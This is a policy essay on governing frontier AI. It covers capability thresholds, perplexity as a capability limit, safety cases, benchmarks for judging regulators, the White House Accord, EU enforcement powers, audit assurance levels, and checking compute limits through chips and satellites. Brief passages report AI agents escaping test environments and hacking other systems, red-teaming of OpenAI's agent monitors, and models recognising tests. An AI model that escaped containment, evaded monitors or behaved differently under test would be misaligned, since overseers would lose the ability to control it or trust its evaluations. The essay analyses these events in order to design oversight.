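Graded schemes sort models by danger and assign safeguards to each grade, so nobody has to decide each case afresh. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two thresholds. A model with *High* capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with *Critical* capability could open new routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards during development too.

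If a duty applies during development, a company has to forecast how dangerous its model will be, because if it waits for test results before tightening security, it will have built the model under the old arrangements. OpenAI acted before it could confirm that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for hacking.

OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves AI has a different timing problem. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes one version, which is crossed when a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". If "several" means three, the company would make fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate before crossing the line. The paper also objects that OpenAI defines neither "generation" nor "several". It proposes halting when an independent body finds that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two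 months. That threshold is clearer, but the body would have to pay people to spend two months on each task or estimate how long the tasks take.

It is also hard to decide which dangers to grade. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that this leaves out any danger that nobody has yet named and learned to measure. The objection has some force, because no test of single agents could have revealed the Hugging Face attack.

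The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer. One company's weak safeguards could therefore lead OpenAI to weaken its own.

Anthropic has used safeguard levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. In May 2025 it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed it. Anthropic thus treated doubt as a reason for stronger safeguards, and an agreement could require all developers to do the same.

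The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires its signatories to use this structure but lets each company propose its own tiers. A company that signs must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must explain where risk becomes unacceptable, leave a safety margin and hold back any model that does not stay within these limits. Every signatory must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Two companies could still put the same model in different tiers and both follow the code.

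*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal of November 2026, would take that choice away from companies. The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set common hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards required at each level. They would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would then test whether the safeguards match the hazard level.

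The proposal draws on two existing scales. The US Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm could spread if nothing contained it. Biosafety levels depend on expert judgement about how a pathogen spreads, how badly it harms people and whether a treatment exists. AI is closer to the pathogens, because nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities the way they can measure an amount of radioactive material. The energy department's practice of grading the hazard before counting any protection would still be worth copying. Otherwise a company could claim a low grade because of its safeguards and then argue that a low-grade model needs few safeguards.

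Six months is a short time for so many agencies, but the larger risk is that they would publish a scale and then not update it as models became too capable for it.

### OpenAI's statement of 30 November

*People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, is the most prominent attempt to make safeguards a condition of progress. Downes (2026), under the same title, quotes its two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and passing each capability threshold should require showing that sufficient safeguards are in place. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. According to Constantin, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

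OpenAI suggests tracking capability with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. The score comes from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns by predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

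OpenAI's chief scientist set out the case a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki (2026) argues that better prediction mainly drives new abilities, so a single score could stand in for general intelligence even when nobody knows which ability will come next. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki proposes common limits that developers would not cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought.

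Models are moving through such windows quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the losses OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on text from its own code that the models had not seen. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A developer would take eleven months to cross Pachocki's window at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one. A body that checked safeguards at each step would have to work at that speed or make developers wait.

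Perplexity also has flaws as a shared measure. Companies split text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models have the same total loss, 910, on the same text, but one company splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600. Their losses per token are then 0.70 and 0.57. Dividing total loss by the number of characters removes the difference, and OpenAI staff quickly answered that adjusting was not hard. Companies would still have to agree on a common text that none of them had trained on.

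The most detailed reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), came from Anthropic's chief science officer on 4 December. It welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the reply, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

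Kaplan also thinks that a company could deliberately worsen its score while barely reducing the model's real ability, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. He would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may prefer measures that suit its own models, but that preference would not easily explain the GPT-4.5 comparison, which uses OpenAI's models.

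These objections apply to using loss alone, whereas Pachocki proposed "perplexity and other measurements". Loss could still be valuable as one of several measurements, because it may show progress before anyone has written a test for the resulting abilities. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that the score misses at least half the picture but is still worth publishing.

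Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, also raised a more basic objection and wanted limits on compute instead. He argued that if a company stops at a limit but keeps improving its methods, it builds up progress that it can release all at once when the pause ends, or that someone could steal.

As Constantin notes, OpenAI's statement does not specify where the first limit sits, who would check or what would follow a breach. Downes called the statement a fancy way of having no limits. That is too harsh on Pachocki, who at least named a range and a kind of milestone, but it is closer to the truth about the statement itself. The statement also puts no number on "sufficient". A standard for monitorability could include one, for example by requiring a monitor to catch 99 per cent of planted misbehaviour, at an agreed rate of false alarms, in tests the developer has not seen.

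Even then, the developer would have to demonstrate its monitoring on a model below the limit and then use it on a model above the limit. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to get worse as loss falls through his window, and models to recognise tests more often. Small steps between limits would help, because the tested model would then resemble the next one. In September he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. If he is right, the first limit should be close to the level of today's best models.

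### A short safety case

Whatever the limit, a developer needs a way to show that its safeguards are sufficient. The usual tool in dangerous industries is a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a main claim, reasons that would together establish it, and evidence for each reason. Its main advantage over a checklist is that a reader can find the assumption that the rest of the argument depends on. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms write safety cases after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

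In a simple example with invented numbers, a developer claims that offering a model through its own servers for a year carries less than a 1 per cent chance of a cyberattack that costs over $1 billion and would not otherwise have happened.

| Step | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that try to use the model for a major attack | 200 a year | Banned accounts and police reports |
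| Chance that a group gets past the filters | 2% | Attempts by hired experts |
| Chance that account monitoring then misses the group | 10% | Fake criminal accounts planted by testers |
| Chance that an undetected group causes $1 billion of damage | 1% | Simulated networks and past attacks |

Multiplying the four gives 0.4 per cent a year. The developer also includes a 2 per cent chance that somebody steals the model's files and a 10 per cent chance that a theft leads to such an attack, which together add 0.2 per cent. The total is about 0.6 per cent, so the claim seems to hold.

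To support the 2 per cent figure with failed attempts alone, the developer would need about 150 independent ones, by the rule for clean tests. The weakest assumption is that getting past the filters has nothing to do with avoiding detection, which the developer made when it multiplied 2 per cent by 10 per cent. About four of the 200 groups get past the filters each year, and they are probably the most skilled, but the testers' fake accounts imitated ordinary criminals. If monitoring misses half of the skilled groups instead of a tenth, the first part of the risk rises to 2 per cent, the total rises to 2.2 per cent, and the claim fails. The developer could settle this by having people who have already beaten the filters operate the fake accounts.

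People who write safety cases do not always look for such assumptions. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for thirty years. An AI developer whose earlier models caused no disaster could easily make the same mistake, so somebody outside the company should try to find flaws in its safety case.

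Two honest governments could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether to release the model. The developer's home country gets jobs, tax revenue and early access, and might consider 0.6 per cent acceptable. Another country, whose hospitals run on old software and whose companies earn nothing from the model, might tolerate only 0.1 per cent.

The two governments could also disagree about the phrase "would not otherwise have happened". If an equivalent open-weight model is likely to appear in six months, one government might argue that attacks after that date would happen anyway, and halve the estimate. The other could reply that every developer can make this argument about the others, so the combined risk would never be counted against any of them.

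Theft would be the most awkward item for rival states. The home government may think the other state's spies are the most likely thieves and want that 2 per cent to be much lower. The other government knows better than anyone whether it plans to steal the model, but it can hardly offer that knowledge as evidence.

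## What would make supervision of AI developers effective?

The developer supplies most of the numbers in its own safety case, so governments need somebody outside the company to check them. National regulators do this in most dangerous industries, some much better than others. International bodies have graded regulators in aviation and finance for decades, and their experience suggests some tests for AI supervision.

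### How aviation grades regulators

Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has audited how well governments supervise flying. Its auditors assess the national regulator, not airlines, using up to 790 questions. A country's score, called *effective implementation*, is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. A country with satisfactory answers to 480 of 700 applicable questions would score 68.6 per cent, almost exactly the world average for 2024.

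The questions fall under eight "critical elements". ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives the average scores for 159 countries.

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| An agency with staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
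| Guidance and tools for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Countries are better at passing laws than at getting problems fixed, and the gap has grown. Scores for the first five elements, which mostly concern setting up a regulator, rose by an average of 9.6 points in ten years. Scores for the last three, which concern its daily work, rose by 3.7. West and Central African countries average 82.6 per cent for their aviation laws, close to Europe's 84.5, but 35.7 per cent for resolving safety problems, against Europe's 70.5. If reviews under an AI treaty covered only whether each country had an AI law, they would miss most of a difference like this.

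The world average reached 69 per cent in 2025, according to Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. Resolving problems, keeping enough qualified staff and inspecting airlines after licensing them were still the weakest areas.

The score is rough because every question counts equally. In the example above, each is worth about 0.14 points, whether it concerns a missing training record or a missing power to ground an airline. ICAO partly solves this by calculating a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety. Outdated results are harder to deal with. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) counts seven postponements in 2025 against 20 completed activities, and the programme's new head sees a need to explore time limits for old audit results. Auditors identified 2,862 deficiencies that year and closed 985.

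A high score also doesn't prove that flying is safe. ICAO links its audits to the fall in fatal accidents since 1999, but acknowledges that better technology and other measures contributed, and nobody can separate the effects.

### Rules and results in finance

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, gives countries two sets of grades. *Technical compliance* measures whether a country's laws and institutions meet FATF's 40 recommendations. *Effectiveness* measures whether the system achieves 11 "immediate outcomes", such as prosecuting money launderers and confiscating criminals' profits. Assessors rate each outcome high, substantial, moderate or low.

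The two grades can differ widely. Around 2022, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but the figure for effectiveness was only 21 per cent, according to the trade site CoinGeek. Even well-run countries fall short on some outcomes. In May 2026 FATF found Singapore substantially effective on 7 of the 11, which was enough to place it in the mildest of three follow-up categories (Mothership, 2026). FATF (2026) puts more weight on results in its current round of evaluations, and each country now receives a list of what to fix and by when, according to FATF's June 2026 summary.

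FATF's grades come closer than ICAO's to measuring what people care about, but they depend more on judgement. Two teams of auditors would probably agree on whether a country has a procedure for suspending licences, but they could easily disagree on whether it prosecutes money launderers often enough. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018), also argued that FATF's outcomes largely measure activity rather than reductions in crime. In a 2020 article, he estimated that the whole system affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. If that is roughly right, a country could earn a good effectiveness grade while leaving nearly all criminal finances unaffected.

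An AI agreement would need both grades, one for compliance on paper and one for results. A company that publishes a safety framework has complied on paper, but someone has to run a test to find out whether its monitors catch planted misbehaviour.

### The regulator inside the ministry

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety covers civil nuclear power stations. It requires members to give their regulator "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources", and to keep it effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. But the convention has no inspectors or penalties. Members report on themselves at least every three years, and other members read the reports and ask questions.

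Japan was a member from the start. Its nuclear regulator was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2007 a separate peer-review team from the IAEA considered the regulator effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency, though it suggested that the law could make this clearer. Four years later three reactors melted down at Fukushima. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner, and in 2012 Japan created a new regulator outside the ministry.

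An advantage of peer review is that states will accept it. The United States, Russia and China all joined the Convention, and they might well have refused a treaty that let foreigners close their reactors. In Japan, though, more than a decade of peer review did not bring about the separation the Convention required.

### Four tests

These regimes suggest four tests for an AI supervisor.

1. **Independence.** Can the company choose, pay or dismiss its supervisor, and does the supervisor's own employer want the company to succeed? American aviation officials let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX.
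2. **Access.** Can the supervisor see what it needs to without the company's permission? ICAO requires aviation law to give inspectors access to aircraft, facilities, staff and records. For AI, the equivalent includes unreleased models, training runs and the logs of what internal agents have done.
3. **Competence.** Does the supervisor have enough people who understand what they are looking at? ICAO recommends pay and conditions that let regulators recruit and keep qualified staff. That is expensive when the best AI researchers can earn millions a year in industry.
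4. **Power to act.** Can the supervisor make the company fix a problem or stop what it is doing, and will it? When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems fast enough.

A good result on one test does not make up for a bad result on another. For example, the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had access and legal authority and found many of the problems, but they acted too slowly.

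### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: a company should control its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor to check again, and have independent directors make sure that any problems found are fixed.

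The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The vice president welcomed it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

At first the Accord had no dates either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company also "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, as the White House put it (quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

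These dates are in an odd order because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards to audit against. Its directors could also review compliance before the auditor has reported anything, since the auditor has no deadline for reporting. Each company writes its own standards, at least for now, so an auditor could honestly report full compliance with very weak ones. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, which would help if they succeed.

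Independence is the other weak point, since a company that hires its auditor can usually replace it. American listed companies also pay their own financial auditors, but after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress banned auditors from selling those clients most kinds of consulting and created a public board to inspect the auditors' work. The Accord includes neither measure. Its board committees could still help, because directors who ignore a written warning may later have to explain themselves in court.

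### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could have to pay €900 million. The Act also lets the Commission demand documents and appoint independent experts to test a model, if necessary with access to its source code.

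This is far more power to act than anything in the Accord provides. Access is less certain, because the Act exempts some research. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to Reuters (December 2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such tests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, the Commission would have little power over models never meant for release, such as the OpenAI research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

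The Commission would also struggle to pass the nuclear convention's test of separation, because it promotes European AI and helps to pay for large computing centres. In the Japanese case, the worry was that a promoter would be too lenient. Most of the companies the Commission supervises are American, so the US government may instead suspect that it will be harsh on foreign companies to help local ones. Other governments would find it easier to trust a separate European agency with no industrial policy of its own.

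### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei's proposals start with *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for these evaluators to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

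According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic committed to the arrangement immediately, and evaluators have since begun work there. Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. The comparison is fair for access, but bank examiners work for a public authority, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation.

The second essay, from the end of November, proposes a law that would fill much of that gap. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would have to test it. All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if it found the risk to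 the public unacceptable and had followed a defined procedure.

| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Competence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** | The company hires the auditor | Not specified | No required qualifications | The auditor reports and the board acts |
| **European Commission** | A public body that also promotes AI | Documents, models and code, with a dispute over research models | Its own staff and outside experts | Fines and market restrictions |
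| **Anthropic's evaluators today** | There by invitation | Close to an employee's | Specialist organisations | They can report problems but not block anything |
| **Amodei's proposed law** | Public agencies and licensed testers | Close to an employee's, by law | An agency licenses the testers | The government can block release, training and internal use |

Amodei also wants to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. He worries about AI systems that build their own successors faster than people can check them.

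The effect of a waiting period depends on how quickly models follow one another. Suppose a company produces a significantly better model every 120 days. With a 90-day wait, it could use its newest model to help develop the next one for only 30 of those days. If new models came every 60 days, engineers would always work with an older model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would leave 106 of the 120 days.

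Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much delay this would cause. In their model, a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a wait of 14 days delays it by about two weeks. Anthropic is also postponing the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, which the group estimates would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The waiting period therefore seems to matter more than the postponement, though all these figures are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, together with caps on the compute that companies use for AI research.

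A supervisor would have to decide what the rule covers, because Amodei does not define "significantly greater capabilities" in the passage Lifland quotes. It would also have to decide whether the rule applies when a company uses the new model to write general-purpose software that happens to speed up its researchers. An embedded evaluator with usage logs could investigate such cases, which an annual auditor could not, but would still need a written rule on which uses count as improving the next model.

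The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule would demand even more of supervisors. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that outside assessors enforce a maximum level of risk, such as less than 1 per cent existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would run a total risk of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 per cent. Hardly any government would knowingly accept that, though the proposal gives the 1 per cent limit only as an illustration. Assessors would also need to distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 2 per cent risk of an event that has never happened. The AI Futures Project concedes that the system would take time to prepare and might be difficult to run competently.

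### What outsiders have found so far

Outside access has already been useful. METR's investigators corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack, even though they had only six days on site. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (22 October 2026) reported gaps in how OpenAI had been monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). By ICAO's standards, this is a proposed correction that somebody still has to verify, and METR can do so only if OpenAI gives it access again.

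Two weeks before METR's report came out, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

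The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company needs rules about confidential information, and an employee who works with an evaluator could break them. But evaluators learn a great deal from conversations with staff, and staff who fear for their jobs will say less, whatever the reason for these dismissals. American banks can give examiners legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else, and the law protects bank employees who report violations to examiners. An AI law could similarly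 protect both companies and staff by letting staff answer an accredited evaluator's questions and making the evaluator responsible for keeping the answers confidential.

### Grading the audit itself

A foreign government that hears a company has passed an "audit" doesn't know how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. At level 1, auditors examine a particular system with limited time and access, roughly what outside testers get now. Higher levels require deeper access to non-public information and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, auditors check continuously and use methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

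The difference matters when a company keeps its strongest model in-house. A level 1 audit of the product it sells could be accurate and still leave out the stronger model. A level 4 audit should find it, because the auditors would not depend on the company's list of models. Rival states would want something close to level 4 before they relied on each other's audits. Nobody has yet done such an audit at an AI company.

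The levels indicate how much confidence to place in an auditor's findings, so a company could get a level 4 audit with terrible results. They also give the auditor no power to stop anything. Still, they would make the Accord's promise much easier to judge. As the promise stands, a company could hire an auditor for a brief level 1 audit and truthfully announce that it had met the 31 December deadline.

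### Would supervision entrench the largest companies?

David Sacks, who called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", has a reasonable argument about costs. Suppose a team of embedded evaluators costs $10 million a year, including the staff time needed to help them. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 20 per cent for a start-up that takes in $50 million. Large companies can also afford lawyers to help shape the rules.

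Other regulation has increased market concentration, at least for a while. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites dropped 15 per cent of their outside technology suppliers for European users just after the EU's data protection law took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, which raised market concentration by 17 per cent. The overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators scrutinised most closely.

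The usual reply is to exempt small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have over $500 million in annual revenue. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model can afford an audit. The exemption will work less well as training becomes cheaper, because a small company may eventually be able to build a model as dangerous as today's largest. Regulators would then have to either burden the small company with supervision or leave a dangerous model unsupervised, and Sacks's objection is not a reason to leave it unsupervised.

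Someone who dislikes audits might prefer lawsuits, because a company pays damages only if it causes harm, but lawsuits alone are not enough for the largest risks. A company can lose only what it has, so if one worth $10 billion causes $500 billion of damage, a lawsuit can recover at most 2 per cent of that. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness but also thinks liability alone is not enough. He wants federal law to be a minimum that individual states can exceed. This makes Sacks's worry worse, because a start-up would find it harder than Anthropic would to follow many different sets of rules.

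Much of the problem comes from making each company pay for its own supervision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from fees on the industry but decides for itself what to inspect. A levy of 0.05 per cent of revenue on AI developers would raise $25 million from the $50 billion company and $25,000 from the start-up. With that money, a public body rather than the companies could choose the evaluators and send them where the risk was greatest.

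## How could a state know that another state is keeping an AI agreement?

A well-funded American supervisor with full access could satisfy Washington that OpenAI and Anthropic were following the rules, but Beijing would still have to take Washington's word for it. Most proposals for checking on a rival state therefore focus on the chips that developers use to train models, because foreigners can partly observe those chips for themselves.

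### How long does a forbidden training run take?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and weeks or months of work, so it is hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that governments can deny chips to a buyer and count the operations the chips perform, which is much harder to do with data or ideas. Few companies can make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory.

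The length of a training run depends on how many operations it requires and how fast the chips perform them. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and about twice as many in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the 16-bit maximum, 10,000 chips perform 4×10¹⁸. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP), the level at which California's law begins to apply, would take about 289 days. With 100,000 chips it would take about 29 days.

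| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

Suppose inspectors make unannounced visits at random times, on average once every 90 days, and always recognise a forbidden run in progress. They would have a 96 per cent chance of catching the 289-day run but only a 28 per cent chance of catching the 29-day one. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching the 29-day run, they would have to visit about every 13 days on average.

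Detection and response together have to take less time than the violator needs to finish the run. If governments need two weeks to respond, inspectors have to find the 29-day run in its first 15 days, which means visiting about once a week. For a seven-hour run, visits would be useless, and people or devices would have to monitor the chips continuously.

The choice of limit therefore largely determines how intrusive the checking must be. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set limit. Those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

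### What states could do now

A state can gather intelligence and satellite images without the other state's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building that size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an automated classifier of satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

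The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But it applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the upper end would be hard to hide.

Satellites could therefore help a good deal in checking compliance with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, since a single site small enough to escape notice would usually need most of a year or longer to exceed it. They would help much less with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 chips could reach in a month.

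Chip accounting begins with production and sales records. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, 1 per cent of which would fill a 10,000-chip site.

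Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and one training run might be split across several small data centres. Once a state has declared its chips, inspectors could use the IAEA's sampling formula to decide how many to check.

A chip can also help show where it is. Servers at known places send it a coded question and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. That is often precise enough to identify the country, but not the building. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

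The United States already wants such checks to enforce its own controls on chip exports. Large-scale smuggling undermines those controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Nvidia will require some cloud providers outside the United States to use a tool that confirms the identity and location of its chips, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (1 December 2026). American officials will audit the results, so Beijing is unlikely to treat the tool as neutral. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

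Inspectors could start visiting data centres almost immediately if governments let them in. They could count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras to check that no chips leave. They could also easily confirm that a chip is switched off. It is much harder to tell what a running chip is doing, because the same chip can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions.

For this reason, as David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, though better tools would let them reopen. David is a self-described non-expert, but specialists have reached much the same view. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require operators to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors could not verify.

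People who work on a secret project may also reveal it. If 200 people know about a forbidden run and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. In practice the chances are not independent, since a government that punishes one informant frightens the others, and officials would choose loyal people. Foreign inspectors could interview researchers and look for inconsistencies, but the success of this depends on how well people lie.

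### Finding out what the chips are doing

One fairly simple method limits the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas chips answering questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

Suppose a group's outside connection carries 10 megabytes a second. Sending out 100,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, would use less than a twentieth of that. But one complete update to a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, is 200 gigabytes and would take more than five and a half hours to send. Training may need many thousands of these updates.

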